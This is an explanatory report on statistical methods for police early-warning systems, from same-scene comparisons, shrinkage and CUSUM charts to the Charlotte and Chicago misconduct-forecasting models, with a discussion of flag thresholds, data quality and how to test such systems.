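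Ridgeway and MacDonald (2009) took the idea further in *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates*, using about 500,000 pedestrian stops in New York. For each officer, they weighted other officers' stops to match the officer's own in time, place and circumstances. They then tested whether Black and Hispanic people made up a larger share of the officer's stops than of the matched set. They measured the race of the people stopped, but the method would also work for use of force.

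Ridgeway and MacDonald also accounted for testing many people at once. They compared nearly 3,000 officers and flagged 15, using a method that controls the false discovery rate, the share of flags expected to be wrong. A rule that flags any result with a one-in-40 chance of arising by luck would flag about 75 of 3,000 officers even if none had done anything unusual.

A department could account for severity by giving points, say one for a wrestling hold and five for a baton strike, but this adds a lot of noise. If an officer averages two holds a year and one baton strike every ten years, the strikes contribute only a fifth of the average score but more than half of the score's variance from year to year. It is better to compare each level of force separately. The most serious force, such as a baton strike to the head, is too rare to compare, but someone should review every case anyway.

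Officers who are new to the job have small expected counts. An officer three months in might have an expected count of 0.5, so a single event gives a ratio of two, which is almost no evidence of a problem.

### Comparing officers at the same scene

Even two officers on the same beat on the same night meet different people. In *Which police officers escalate force?* (2026), Greg Ridgeway, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, avoids this problem by comparing only officers who were at the same incident. The method depends on the suspect, the lighting and the hour being the same for everyone there.

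Take the simplest case, in which Hale and Ortiz both attend, and only one of them uses force. Let h and o stand for the two officers' tendencies to use it. The chance that it was Hale is

h ÷ (h + o)

Anything that makes force more likely for both officers, such as a suspect with a knife, multiplies h and o by the same amount and cancels out, so nobody has to measure it. Suppose exactly one of the two uses force in each of ten incidents, and it is Hale in eight of them. The best estimate is that Hale's tendency to use force is four times Ortiz's. But if the two were equally inclined, Hale would still account for eight or more of the ten about 5% of the time.

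The full model covers any number of officers and four levels of force, from 0 (witnessing) to 3 (deadly or potentially deadly). Given the levels used at a scene, it compares the actual assignment of those levels to officers with every other possible assignment. If one officer witnessed the incident, one restrained the suspect and one struck him, there are six possible assignments.

Ridgeway applied the model to Seattle police data from April 2014 to March 2021, which covered 4,821 force incidents and 1,503 officers. It flagged nine officers as likely to be in the top 5% for force used relative to their peers. One of them, Officer 1006, attended nine incidents and used low-level force in eight. In seven of those eight, no other officer used force, according to Penn Today. The model estimated that the officer's risk of using low-level force instead of none was 27 times that of the average peer.

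The estimate for Officer 1006 is very uncertain because it rests on only nine incidents. Ridgeway's range works out to between about 6 and about 176 times the average. The same officer's risk of using Level 2 force instead of Level 1 was only 3% greater than the average peer's. So in Seattle the model mostly distinguished officers who use force from those who stand by, rather than those who use serious force from those who use mild force.

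The method handles testing many officers well because it estimates each officer's probability of being in the top 5%. The nine flagged officers had probabilities from 0.80 to 1.00, which add up to about 8.3, so under the model fewer than one of the nine flags should be wrong on average. But the top 5% would be more than 50 officers, so the method misses most of them.

Incidents with a single officer present contribute nothing, so Ridgeway left out 808 of them. If Hale was alone with the teenager in August, that encounter would not count. A fight in which every officer used the same level of force would not count either. The method also needs the names of officers who were present but did nothing, which many departments don't record, although Chicago's consent decree now requires it. A new officer has few shared incidents and can be compared only with officers linked to them through incidents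 and shared colleagues.

The model also assumes that officers at a scene act independently, but partners often don't. One may always do the talking while the other physically restrains people, and Ridgeway acknowledges that a department may have told an officer to go first. He treats a flag as a reason to review the officer's incidents and video, not as proof. At the other end of the scale, the model identified 13 officers who were likely to be in the bottom 5%. They may be supervisors or skilled at calming people down, or they may be failing to help their colleagues.

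The model's largest gap for an early-warning system is that it assigns each officer a single tendency to use force for all seven years. It can show that an officer uses more force than colleagues, but not that the officer is getting worse. A department could estimate the tendency separately for two periods, though nine incidents would be too few for that. In 2024 Ridgeway was working with the Seattle police to build the method into their early-warning system.

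### Shrinking short records towards the group's rate

A recruit with two uses of force in the first three months is on course for eight a year. Nobody should believe that figure, and shrinkage is a formal way of discounting it. It moves each officer's rate towards the group's, by a large amount if the record is short and by a small amount if it is long:

adjusted rate = (officer's events + w × group's rate) ÷ (officer's years + w)

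In effect, the formula adds w years of an average officer's record to each officer's own. The department can calculate w from its own data. If all officers were identical, the variance of their annual counts (a measure of spread) would be about equal to the average, as in a Poisson distribution. If the average is two but the variance is three, the extra one reflects real differences between officers, and w is the average divided by that extra, 2 ÷ 1 = 2 years. When officers truly differ less, w is larger and the formula treats more of the variation in their counts as chance.

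| Officer | Record | Raw rate a year | Adjusted rate | Chance that the true rate is four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit | 2 events in 3 months | 8 | 2.7 | 12% |
| One bad year | 5 events in 1 year | 5 | 3.0 | 16% |
| Veteran | 25 events in 5 years | 5 | 4.1 | 55% |

The recruit has the highest raw rate and the lowest adjusted one. The last column is the most useful for deciding whom to look at, because it shows how sure the department can be. It also reduces the problem of many comparisons, since an officer needs a long record as well as a high rate to stand out among 1,000. The column assumes that true rates follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like curve skewed to the right.

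Shrinkage also predicts how much flagged officers' use of force will drop the next year. In this department, where officers do differ, a threshold of five would flag about 88 people in a year. They would average 5.9 uses of force that year and 3.3 the next, even without any help. This 44% drop is smaller than the 63% expected if officers did not differ, because some of those flagged really do use more force.

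*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2018) used an approach of this kind, called empirical Bayes, on some 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers from 2002 to 2014. The worst 1% of officers had almost five times as many payouts in civil rights lawsuits as the average officer, according to the Institute for Policy Research's summary of the study, *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2018). The number of allegations against officers also didn't change when they moved to another district. This is fairly good evidence that the differences came from the officers rather than their postings, although an officer may ask for the same kind of work in the new district.

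With shrinkage, a department takes longer to identify a recruit who really is dangerous. The adjusted rate also depends on the comparison group. Officers tend to draw more complaints in their first three years, so a department should move a recruit's rate towards that of other recruits. For serious force, the method gives almost no information about individuals. If officers use it once in 20 years on average and w is 20 years, one use in an officer's first year raises the adjusted rate from 0.05 to 0.095 a year.

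Like the same-scene model, shrinkage estimates an officer's level over a period. Detecting a change takes another tool.

### Charts that detect a sustained rise

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a machine starts to drift. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that climbs when events come faster than they should and falls back towards zero when they don't. Each month, the department calculates

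new total = old total + events this month − K

and replaces any negative result with zero. When the total reaches a set limit, the chart signals. K lies between the normal monthly rate, m₀, and the raised rate that the department wants to catch, m₁:

K = (m₁ − m₀) ÷ (ln m₁ − ln m₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an officer who averages two uses of force a year, m₀ is one-sixth a month. To catch a doubling, m₁ is one-third, and K comes to 0.24, or roughly a quarter. So each event adds one point and each month takes away a quarter.

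Hale's chart rises to 0.75 in February and returns to zero by May. It rises to 0.75 again in June, returns to zero in September, and ends October at 0.75. If the system had recorded the August shove, the October total would be 1.75. Either way, the chart stays well below the signal limit of 3.25.

The limit sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. With a limit of 3.25, an officer whose rate hasn't changed sets off a false signal about once every 205 months, or 17 years, which means about 58 false signals a year among 1,000 officers. An officer whose rate doubles sets off the signal after 27 months on average. The simple threshold of five events a year produces a similar number of false flags, 53, and takes about 32 months to catch a doubling. The chart is only about five months faster because two events a year provide so little information.

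Charts work far better for a whole department. Weitzman (1999), in *Statistical Monitoring of Police Force for Rapid Detection of Changes in Frequency*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, applied them to monthly totals from the Oakland police, who used force about 25 times a month in 1995. The charts detected a fall in the use of force that began that April. The chart signalled the fall in July when set to allow one false alarm every ten months on average, in September when set to allow one every 100 months, and in December when set to allow one every 1,000 months. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore delayed the signal by only five months. No published study seems to have tested such a chart on individual officers.

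A chart can adjust for workload if K, the monthly deduction, is proportional to the officer's expected count for that month. To catch a doubling, K is 1.44 times that count, so it doubles when Hale moves to a shift with twice as much force. Weitzman also used a self-starting version, which estimates the normal rate from incoming data, beginning with as few as four months. That works for Oakland's totals, but not for a recruit. An officer who averages two events a year has a 51% chance of having none in the first four months, and against a baseline of zero any event looks like a rise. A recruit's chart should start from the rate of other recruits.

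A CUSUM counts a shove and a baton strike alike, so a department that cares about severity needs a second chart for serious force, though that chart will almost never signal. A CUSUM is also slow to react to a sudden burst, such as four events in one month. Weitzman ran a simpler chart alongside the CUSUM that checks each month separately. Whenever the department changes how it records events, all the charts have to restart.

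### How many months of records are enough

The amount of data needed depends on the number of expected events much more than on the method. Suppose that a department knows an officer's normal rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% risk of a false flag. It needs a period in which it would normally expect about ten events:

months needed ≈ 120 ÷ normal events a year

An officer who averages two uses of force a year takes five years to reach 10 expected events. If each of 1,000 officers has a 5% risk of being falsely flagged, the department would get about 50 false flags. Reducing that to about one would take around 22 expected events per officer, or 11 years at the same rate.

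The other methods differ mainly in how they use the available data. Shrinkage gives an estimate from the first day, but with the figures above, an officer's own record carries less weight than the group's until it is 24 months long. The CUSUM chart took 27 months on average to detect a doubling, and can detect a steeper rise sooner. The same-scene method depends on the number of shared incidents rather than the number of months. In Ridgeway's seven years of data, the flagged officers had attended between 7 and 79 incidents.

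A department cannot expect to detect a typical officer's escalation within a year by counting uses of force. If it wants an earlier signal, it can accept many false flags and use them only to choose which footage to watch, or it can count something that happens more often. An officer who averages 20 foot chases a year will have about ten in six months, which is enough to detect a doubling if a person has confirmed each chase on the video. But a doubling of foot chases may not predict future harm.

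## Forecasting misconduct and deciding how many officers to flag

A forecasting model turns an officer's past records into a risk score, without having to show that the officer has changed. The department ranks its officers by score and flags as many from the top as it chooses.

Most of the public evidence comes from two projects, one in Charlotte, North Carolina, and one in Chicago. Both models did better than chance and simple rules, but in both cities most of the officers flagged did not go on to have the predicted outcome.

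### Choices that come before the model

A model predicts whatever its builders label as the bad outcome. People most want to prevent serious harm, but it is rare. In Chicago, about 0.6% of officers had a sustained complaint of excessive force in a two-year period, which leaves a model few cases to learn from. Complaints of every kind are far more common, but officers in busy districts collect them even when they behave well. Stoddard and colleagues, who built the Chicago model, chose to predict sustained complaints about on-duty conduct, such as excessive force, wrongful arrest and verbal abuse, which 1.9% of officers had over two years. When they predicted all on-duty complaints instead, officers' activity and assignments explained 67% of the variation in risk scores, compared with 41% for sustained complaints. Jens Ludwig, one of the three researchers, told an interviewer for the Hoover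 Institution that the extra complaints in busy districts were disproportionately ones investigators did not sustain.

The length of the forecast matters less than the date attached to each outcome. The Chicago team trained models on outcomes over one, two and four years, and all three ranked officers in nearly the same way. Because an investigation can take years, the team dated misconduct by the incident and not by the finding. A department building a model today will have many recent incidents with no finding yet, so it has to train the model on conduct that is several years old.

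The model must use only what the department knew on the day of the forecast. A forecast for January 2015 can't use the fact that investigators sustained a complaint in 2016, because that may be the outcome it is meant to predict. Recruits have almost no record to use, but background checks could fill part of the gap. *Police Misconduct Often Traceable to Warning Signs before Hire*, in Forensic Magazine, describes a study of 6,075 officers at more than 150 US agencies. Those with a record of professional misconduct before they were hired were over six times more likely to be fired from the new job. Bad credit was also a warning sign, though a department might find it hard to justify flagging an officer for it.

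Finally, the builders need to test the model on officers and later dates that were not in its training data. Later dates matter because a department uses the model to predict future misconduct.

### The Charlotte-Mecklenburg model

Carton, Helsby and colleagues (2016) described what they believed was the first use of machine learning to predict adverse events from a police department's internal data, in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events*. (Chicago Booth Review dates the model to 2017.) The Charlotte-Mecklenburg police, a force of about 1,800 officers, gave them nearly all its recorded data: 14 million dispatch events, 1.6 million traffic stops, 350,000 arrests, 1.4 million training records, 20,000 internal affairs records and the history of flags from its existing system.

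The team turned these into 432 inputs for each officer. Most were counts, such as arrests in a given period or calls involving suicides or young children, which might cause stress. Others compared the officer with colleagues in the same division and beat, or measured a sudden rise in arrests over six months. The model then estimated whether the officer would have an "adverse event" in the next year, a term that covered preventable car accidents and injuries as well as sustained complaints and unjustified force.

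The best model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an officer's record. The team tested the model by training it on earlier years and forecasting later ones, repeating this for several periods. They also compared it with the department's existing thresholds, such as three uses of force within 90 days.

| | Old thresholds | Model |
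|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Flagged officers who had an adverse event | 43 | 48 |
| Flagged officers who did not | 624 | 427 |
| Officers with an adverse event whom the system missed | 40 | 35 |

The model flagged 12% more of the officers who went on to have an adverse event, with 32% fewer false positives. The drop in false positives is the more reliable result, because the 12% gain amounts to five officers.

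The raw counts also show that the old system's thresholds were barely better than chance. The comparison covers 1,509 officers, 83 of whom had an adverse event. (That is 5.5%, lower than the 8% to 9% that the team gives for a typical year.) The thresholds flagged 667 officers, or 44%, and found 43 of the 83. Flagging 667 officers at random would have found about 37. The model flagged 475 officers and found 48 of the 83, nearly twice the 26 or so expected from a random draw of that size. Even so, nine in ten of the officers the model flagged had no adverse event in the following year.

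Later papers report different gains. For the same department, Helsby, Carton and colleagues (2018), in *Early Intervention Systems: Predicting Adverse Interactions Between Police and the Public*, reported preliminary results of 75% more true positives and 20% fewer false positives. A 75% gain on the 2016 counts would mean finding 75 of the 83 officers, so the 2018 figures must come from a different comparison, perhaps with other years or another number of flags. *Aequitas* (2018), a paper about software that checks models for bias, describes a similar system in an unnamed major US city. That system found 10% to 15% more high-risk officers than the department's old one and cut the false positive rate by 40%. Of the 100 officers it scored highest, 28 had an adverse event.

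A buyer can't compare these percentages, because each depends on how badly the old system performed and how many officers each system flagged. A buyer could compare the systems using precision and recall at a stated number of flags, along with the base rate.

### The Chicago model and its accuracy

The Chicago study is larger, and its team published far more detail. Stoddard and colleagues work at the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre that helped the city's police meet the terms of a consent decree. Their data have one entry for each officer in each year from 2010 to 2018, a total of 113,768 officer-years. Each entry records the officer's complaints, force reports, attendance, overtime, arrests, stops and assignments over the previous five years, and whether misconduct followed in the next two. The team built one model to predict sustained on-duty complaints and another to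 predict off-duty complaints, whatever their outcome, about matters such as domestic incidents, drink and drugs, or fights. About 5% of officers had an off-duty complaint over two years.

The team used gradient-boosted trees. The first decision tree makes a rough estimate for each officer, and each later tree learns to correct the remaining errors, for up to 500 trees. To score officers the model had not seen, the team divided the force at random into thirds, trained on two and scored the third. They repeated this ten times with new random divisions and averaged the scores.

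The usual summary of such a model's performance is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen officer who went on to have the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen officer who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The on-duty model scored 0.752 and the off-duty model 0.682, similar to the AUCs of tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again or skip a hearing.

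An AUC of 0.752 can make a model seem more useful than it is, because it measures ranking across the whole force, while a department acts only on the very top of the list. Of the 1% of officers ranked highest for on-duty risk, 12.3% had a sustained on-duty complaint in the next two years, 6.7 times the average. For the off-duty model, the figure was 29.9%, or 6.2 times the average. Officers with the highest on-duty risk also tended to have high off-duty risk, but most of those with the highest off-duty risk had only average on-duty risk.

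A department that wants scores its officers can check could reasonably use logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs in a single formula. When the team flagged 5% of the force, it found 20.0% of the officers with on-duty misconduct using logistic regression and 22.2% using the boosted trees, a difference of about five officers in a force the size of Chicago's.

The published procedure for these headline figures tests the model on officers left out of its training data, but it does not separate training and test data by date. The model could therefore score an officer in 2012 using what happened to other officers in 2017. Ludwig told the Hoover interviewer that the model was tested on a new period as well as new officers, but the paper describes a split by officer only. A live forecast would probably be somewhat less accurate, and another of the team's experiments gives an idea of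 how much.

### When the complaint data are wrong

Complaint records contain investigators' findings, which may differ from what officers did. If well-connected officers tend to escape findings, a model trained on those findings will learn to predict who lacks connections. Stoddard and colleagues call such a model a "clout" predictor, and they used events in Chicago to test for this problem.

After the city released video of an officer shooting the teenager Laquan McDonald, Chicago issued body-worn cameras from mid-2016 and overhauled its complaint investigation agency in 2017. From 2017, investigators sustained many more on-duty complaints, while total complaints, reports of force and police shootings fell. The rise in sustained complaints is most likely because investigators caught a larger share of misconduct, not because officers committed more of it.

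The team trained an early model on outcomes from before the change and a late model on outcomes from after it. Each model then used records from 2017 to flag the top 2% of officers, or 247 people.

| Flagged by | Officers | Share with a later sustained on-duty complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 66 | 27.3% |
| Late model only | 181 | 22.1% |
| Early model only | 181 | 6.1% |
| Neither | 11,885 | 2.4% |

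The late model was correct on 23.5% of its flags and the early model on 11.7%, while 2.9% of all officers had the outcome. The team concludes that bad data are a concern but not a fatal one, since the early model was still right four times as often as chance. That is fair, but the small overlap between the models matters as much. Each model flagged 247 officers and only 66 were on both lists, so better investigations changed nearly three-quarters of the names.

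The late model may have had an unfair advantage, since it learned from the same years it was tested on, while the early model had to predict later years. To check, the team repeated the comparison for off-duty complaints, where they expected no comparable change in the data. The gap was much smaller, with 21.9% of flags correct for the early model and 25.9% for the late one. They also deleted some of the late period's sustained findings at random, so that the late model had no more cases to learn from than the early one, and it still did better. The early model's age therefore seems to account for a small part of the original gap, and the quality of the investigations for most of it.

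A department that reforms its complaint process should expect its old model to flag the wrong people and should plan to retrain it. The experiment can't detect misconduct that investigators missed both before and after the reform, including any they could not prove because a camera was off.

### Complaints that nobody proved

Chicago officers received an average of 2,915 on-duty complaints a year between 2010 and 2018, and investigators sustained 3.1% of them, or about 90 a year. One of the hardest choices in designing an early-warning system is whether to count the rest, because some are false and others are true but impossible to prove.

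Models predict misconduct much better when they include unsustained complaints. Stoddard and colleagues trained two models only on complaint history and flagged 5% of officers with each. The model that used all complaints found 16.1% of the officers who later had a sustained on-duty complaint, while the model that used only sustained complaints found 8.6%. Flagging officers at random would have found 5%. The same experiment on public data from New York gave 18.6% and 11.4%, respectively.

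They also compared two rules that a department could apply by hand. One flags every officer with a sustained complaint in the past five years, about 7% of the force in Chicago. The other flags the same number of officers, choosing those with the most complaints of any kind. In the next two years, 3.2% of officers flagged by the first rule had a sustained on-duty complaint, compared with 4.9% of those flagged by the second. Similarly, New York officers with the most lawsuits were twice as likely to be named in a future expensive lawsuit as officers who had already been named in one.

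The team's advice is to "focus on patterns, not events". Ludwig thinks most people in policing have the opposite intuition, that a serious past incident is the best predictor of a serious future one. He says that intuition often ends up in the system because the police union and the department negotiate the warning signs.

Officers, however, have an interest in keeping unproven accusations off their records. Stoddard and colleagues cite a review of 178 police union contracts, at least 87 of which limit the use of old disciplinary records, and some departments destroy unsustained complaints. In a policy brief, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) describe this trade-off as possibly the most important in designing these systems. The evidence supports keeping the records for forecasting, but it does not support treating any single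 unsustained complaint as true. The prediction is based on the number of complaints, which can be informative even when some of them are false.

### Ranking officers by past complaints

If past complaints provide most of a model's predictive power, a department may not need the model. Stoddard and colleagues ranked officers by the number of complaints in the past two years and flagged the top 5%. This found 16.4% of the officers who later had a sustained on-duty complaint, compared with 22.2% for the full model. They report yearly totals of 36 officers for the ranking and 53 for the model, although 16.4% would be closer to 39 if 22.2% is 53. In New York, where the public data contain no reports of force, the ranking found 17.6% and the model 18.6%.

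The team estimates that a ranking costs about $500,000 to set up and a custom model up to $5 million. They calculate that a ranking would repay its cost within two years in a force of Chicago's size, assuming flagged officers receive training that cuts misconduct by a fifth.

Most of the extra accuracy comes from counting several kinds of event, and detail about each event adds very little. The model found 21.0% of the officers using 30 simple counts, such as complaints, uses of force, arrests and days absent. It found 22.2% using 800 detailed inputs, including the type of force and the result of each investigation.

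Small departments have another reason to use the simple ranking. The team trained models on random subsets of Chicago officers to imitate smaller forces. With fewer than 200 officers, the model did worse than the ranking. It clearly outperformed the ranking at predicting on-duty misconduct only with about 1,000 officers, and about 80 US departments are that large. A small department could use a model built elsewhere, but nobody has shown that one city's model works in another with different complaint and recording habits.

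### Whether the score only measures how busy an officer is

Activity and assignment explained less than half of the variation in Chicago's on-duty risk scores and only 18% of the variation in off-duty scores, so officers with similar arrests, stops and postings could have very different scores. This is evidence against the objection, often made by officers, that these systems punish hard work.

The team removed from each score the part predicted by activity and assignment, then flagged officers again. The adjusted and original scores agreed on 456 of 632 officers. Where they disagreed, the original scores were the better forecast. Of the officers flagged only by the original scores, 10% later had a sustained on-duty complaint, compared with 6.3% of those flagged only by the adjusted scores.

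The team takes this as a reason not to adjust. That makes sense if the aim is to predict where the next sustained complaint will occur, since an officer who makes more arrests has more chances to draw one. But an unadjusted forecast doesn't show which officers behave worse than others would in the same job, and an officer contesting a flag will care most about that. A department could give supervisors both the forecast and a comparison with colleagues on similar shifts.

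### How many officers to flag

After the model ranks officers, someone has to decide how many to flag. *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which uses police early-warning systems as its running example, describes the common practice of basing that number on the department's capacity to intervene. In the unnamed city in *Aequitas*, the department had the capacity to work with 10% of its officers.

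Based on Chicago's figures, about 238 officers in a force of 12,500 will have a sustained on-duty complaint within two years.

| Share flagged | Officers flagged | Flagged officers with the outcome | Flagged officers without it | Officers with the outcome who were missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 | 15 | 110 | 223 | 12% | 6% |
| 2% | 250 | 27 | 223 | 211 | 11% | 11% |
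| 5% | 625 | 52 | 573 | 186 | 8% | 22% |

A random choice of 625 officers would include about 12 with the outcome. The model finds more than four times as many, but it misses 186 of the 238 officers with the outcome. A stricter threshold makes the flags a little more reliable but misses even more of these officers. With these scores, no threshold produces both few false positives and few missed cases.

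About one in eight of the 125 officers with the highest scores has the outcome, compared with about one in 11 of the next 125, about one in 15 of the following 375, and one in 64 of everyone else. The list has no natural cut-off, so the threshold depends on what a flag leads to and the burden it creates. If the first step is a three-hour review of an officer's file, flagging 5% of the force takes 1,875 hours, about one employee's year, which a department may consider a good use of the time. If a flag led straight to a transfer, even flagging only 1% of the force would move seven officers without the outcome for every one with it.

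The misses also limit how much misconduct flagging can prevent. If an intervention cut misconduct by a fifth among the 625 flagged officers, the number of officers with the outcome would fall by only about ten, from 238. Most misconduct comes from officers with ordinary scores, because there are so many of them. Training and supervision for the whole force have to address that misconduct.

Chicago has not yet settled its threshold for flagging officers. According to WTTW News' *System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints Won’t Be Ready*, the police could have rolled out the Crime Lab's system across the city in May 2021, but commanders moved the staff who would have run it to patrol. The city has since scrapped that system and in 2025 chose a company, Benchmark Analytics, to build another. O'Malley (2026), the police chief of staff, wrote in an *April Progress Report* to the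 mayor and city council that the new system will combine predictive models with older rule-based alerts, that staff were still refining the thresholds, and that the department aims to launch it in 2027. The report contains no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the new models work better than ranking officers by complaints.

### What a wrong flag may be

The 573 officers in the bottom row count as false positives because no investigator sustained an on-duty complaint against them in two years. Some did nothing wrong, but others may have committed misconduct that the outcome doesn't cover or that nobody proved.

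The first group is partly visible in the records. Stoddard and colleagues counted any sustained complaint, off-duty complaint or suspension as a negative event. Of the officers in the top 2% by on-duty risk, 27% had at least one such event, compared with 9% of all officers. So roughly 40 of the 223 apparent false positives in the 2% row had some other trouble on record, including minor matters such as a suspension for missing a court date.

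Unproved misconduct is harder to estimate, though the Chicago reforms give a hint. When investigators began to sustain more complaints, they confirmed misconduct by many officers whom the early model had scored too low. Suppose that in the table investigators had caught only half the officers who broke the rules, and that they were equally likely to catch flagged and unflagged officers. About 104 of the 625 flagged officers would then have broken the rules, and precision would double to 17%. Recall would stay at 22%, because the number of unflagged officers who broke the rules would double too.

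Undetected misconduct could make the flags look worse than they are, but it doesn't make the model better at finding every officer who commits misconduct. It also gives a supervisor no grounds to assume that a particular flagged officer with a clean record is hiding something. Records can also include wrongful findings of misconduct. Steven Davis, who interviewed Ludwig, pointed out that the study treats every sustained finding as true, and that the share of wrongful findings could be higher where investigators face different pressures.

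### A long record and a recent change

These scores mostly reflect an officer's record over several years. The Chicago inputs are counts over the past one, two and five years, and the strongest signal is the number of complaints. In Charlotte the best predictors came from an officer's internal affairs history. One input counted uses of force during traffic stops over 15 years, and the risk score jumped at about seven uses.

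An officer whose conduct is deteriorating may therefore score no higher than one whose conduct has always been poor. For example, of two hypothetical officers, Marsh has drawn two complaints a year for five years, while Dunn drew none for four years and then four in the last year.

| | Marsh | Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the past year | 2 | 4 |
| Complaints in the past two years | 4 | 4 |
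| Complaints in the past five years | 10 | 4 |

A ranking by two-year complaints would tie them, and a ranking over five years would put Marsh far ahead. Marsh may well be more likely to have a sustained complaint, so the five-year ranking could be right as a forecast. But only Dunn shows the pattern people usually mean by an early warning, and something may have happened in Dunn's life that a supervisor could help with. A model with all three counts could in principle tell the two apart, because boosted trees can learn that many recent complaints on a short record are a bad sign. Carton and colleagues gave their model explicit measures of sudden change but did not report how much those measures added. A department that wants to catch escalation should check each officer's own history separately, though small counts limit what that check can show, rather than assume that a risk score already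 includes it.

Long records are also little help in predicting when something will go wrong. Carton and colleagues tried to predict which dispatches would end in an adverse event. Only about one in 10,000 does, so to have enough cases they compared 929 dispatches that ended badly with 8,361 that did not. Details of the call, such as the travel time and whether an officer had initiated it, predicted the outcome nearly as well alone as all the inputs together. Without those details, the model did no better than guessing, even though it still had the officers' histories.

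### Whether recordings would improve the forecast

Both models use only administrative records. Charlotte removed the written narratives from its files before sharing them. Chicago's inputs relate to cameras only indirectly, for example through sustained complaints that an officer failed to switch one on. No published study seems to have added events or language extracted from recordings to a misconduct forecast and measured the effect. Mustafa and Husain cite a system for analysing body-camera audio that two US departments used routinely, although no one had assessed its accuracy.

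Chicago's model found only about three more of the 238 officers when it went from 30 simple inputs to 800 detailed ones, so learning from video exactly how an officer carried out each reported use of force might improve a model very little. The gain could be large if recordings supplied events missing from the files, such as Hale's shove in August, which is in no report or complaint. If unreported force of that kind is common, and the officers involved later get into proven trouble, a count of it would give the model new information.

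A team could test whether recordings improve the forecasts by training one model on administrative records and a second on the same records plus confirmed counts from recordings. Each model would flag the same number of officers at the same date, and after two years the team would check which list included more officers with sustained complaints. A department that deletes routine footage after 90 days would have to start extracting counts now, wait two years for the outcomes, and then wait for the investigations to finish. A department that has kept years of footage could run the test on past data.

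Few departments could do this alone. In a force of 1,000 officers with Chicago's rates, 19 would have the outcome and the first model would find about four of them among its 50 flags. If the second model found six, the department could not tell whether the improvement was due to chance. Even in Chicago, if the second model found 25 officers whom the first had missed but missed 13 whom the first had found, the net gain of 12, from 52 to 64, would be borderline statistically significant. Several departments would have to pool their results, using the same detectors and the same definition of a sustained complaint.

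## Testing the system for error and bias

The results from Charlotte and Chicago show how well two research teams could forecast misconduct from two cities' records. A department that installs an early-warning system has to find out how well its own copy works, with its own cameras, paperwork and officers. It should run four tests, in this order:

1. Compare each detector with labels that people made independently on the department's own footage.
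2. Compare the finished event record with a random audit.
3. Check the risk score against outcomes from dates after its training data ends.
4. Run the whole system silently, so that it stores its flags and nobody acts on them.

If the department tested the risk score first and the score did badly, the department couldn't tell whether the model was poor or the counts used to calculate the score were wrong. No published evaluation seems to cover all four steps.

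### Testing the detectors

The people who label the footage must not see the software's output, or they will tend to agree with it. Mustafa and Husain's check of their AI judge is a good example. Two annotators watched 100 reported events without knowing which system had reported them or what the judge had decided, then settled their disagreements. They counted an event as unsupported if the footage only partly supported it. A department should also record how often its annotators disagree before they settle, which Mustafa and Husain do not report. In the Rochester test of OmniEye, one trained annotator found nearly five times as many windows worth reviewing as the other, so the software's score would have been very different depending on whose labels were used.

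As well as precision and recall for each kind of event, the department needs separate results for conditions such as darkness and shouting.

Rare events make the sample hard to choose. The invented department described earlier makes 100,000 recordings a month, 500 of them with a foot chase, and its detector raises 2,440 alarms and misses 50 chases. A person can measure precision by checking a few hundred of the alarms. Recall is much harder to measure because the 50 missed chases are scattered among 97,560 recordings without an alarm, so a reviewer might watch 2,000 of them and find only one chase.

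Testers can save work by starting from chases the department knows about from another source, such as radio calls in which an officer announced a pursuit, and counting how many the detector found. If it found 126 out of 140, its recall on those chases is 90%, give or take about five points. The figure will be too high if officers announce long chases more often than short ones, since long chases are probably easier to detect.

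### Auditing the event record

Even when a detector passes its test, the system can record events wrongly. It may attribute a punch to the officer whose camera filmed it, for example, or enter one chase four times. To find such mistakes, the department audits shifts drawn at random from the duty roster. Reviewers from outside the officers' chain of command watch all the footage from those shifts, read the reports and write down what each officer did. They then compare their list with the system's, line by line.

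Errors compound from one step to the next. Suppose a department's officers use force 100 times. Cameras record 90 of them, and the detector finds 80% of those, or 72. The system attributes 85% of the 72 to the right officer, which puts 61 under the right name and 11 under a colleague's. A reviewer then confirms 95% of the entries without noticing the wrong names. The final record has 58 uses of force under the right name and 10 under the wrong one, although no step had a success rate below 80%.

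For an officer who uses force five times a year on average, that record would show an average of 2.9, not counting any that belong to colleagues. By the Poisson formula, the officer's chance of reaching Hale's threshold of three in a year falls from 88% to 55%.

Multiplying the percentages assumes that each step fails independently. In practice, the camera, the detector and the reviewer may all fail on the same dark, noisy fight. The system would then catch more than 58 of the 100 incidents, because the failures would overlap. But most of the missed incidents would involve officers who work nights, so comparisons between officers would be worse than one would expect from the total.

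A good result at one step can also hide a bad one at the next. Mustafa and Husain's own system got only 5.7% of the words in its transcripts wrong, but it attributed 27.7% of what people said to the wrong speaker. A supplier could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy for transcripts that often fail to show who made a threat.

### Later dates, then a silent run

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* warns that shuffling all the records and holding back a fifth, a common way to test a model, can put information from the future into the training data. The department should instead use only the data available on a past date to train the model and score every officer, then check what happened next. It should repeat this for several dates, and test its old thresholds and a simple ranking by complaints on the same dates with the same number of flags.

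According to the same paper, a developer who trains the model on the whole incident record can accidentally include investigators' later findings, which a forecast must not use. The developer can catch this by listing the inputs that most affect the score. If "case status" is near the top, later information has probably leaked into the model.

Even a careful test on past dates uses records that include later corrections and late reports, while a live system has only what is in the files at the time. In the last test, developers therefore run the finished system on live data and store the flags where no supervisor can see them. The team that built the police model in *Aequitas* did something close to this, piloting the model in 2016 to check its predictions against later events. The department began using the system in November 2017. The paper calls the pilot successful but gives no figures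 from it.

Like the language scores discussed earlier, the flags have to stay hidden because closer watching turns up more misconduct. Supervisors who saw the flags might also help the officers and so prevent the outcome the test is meant to measure.

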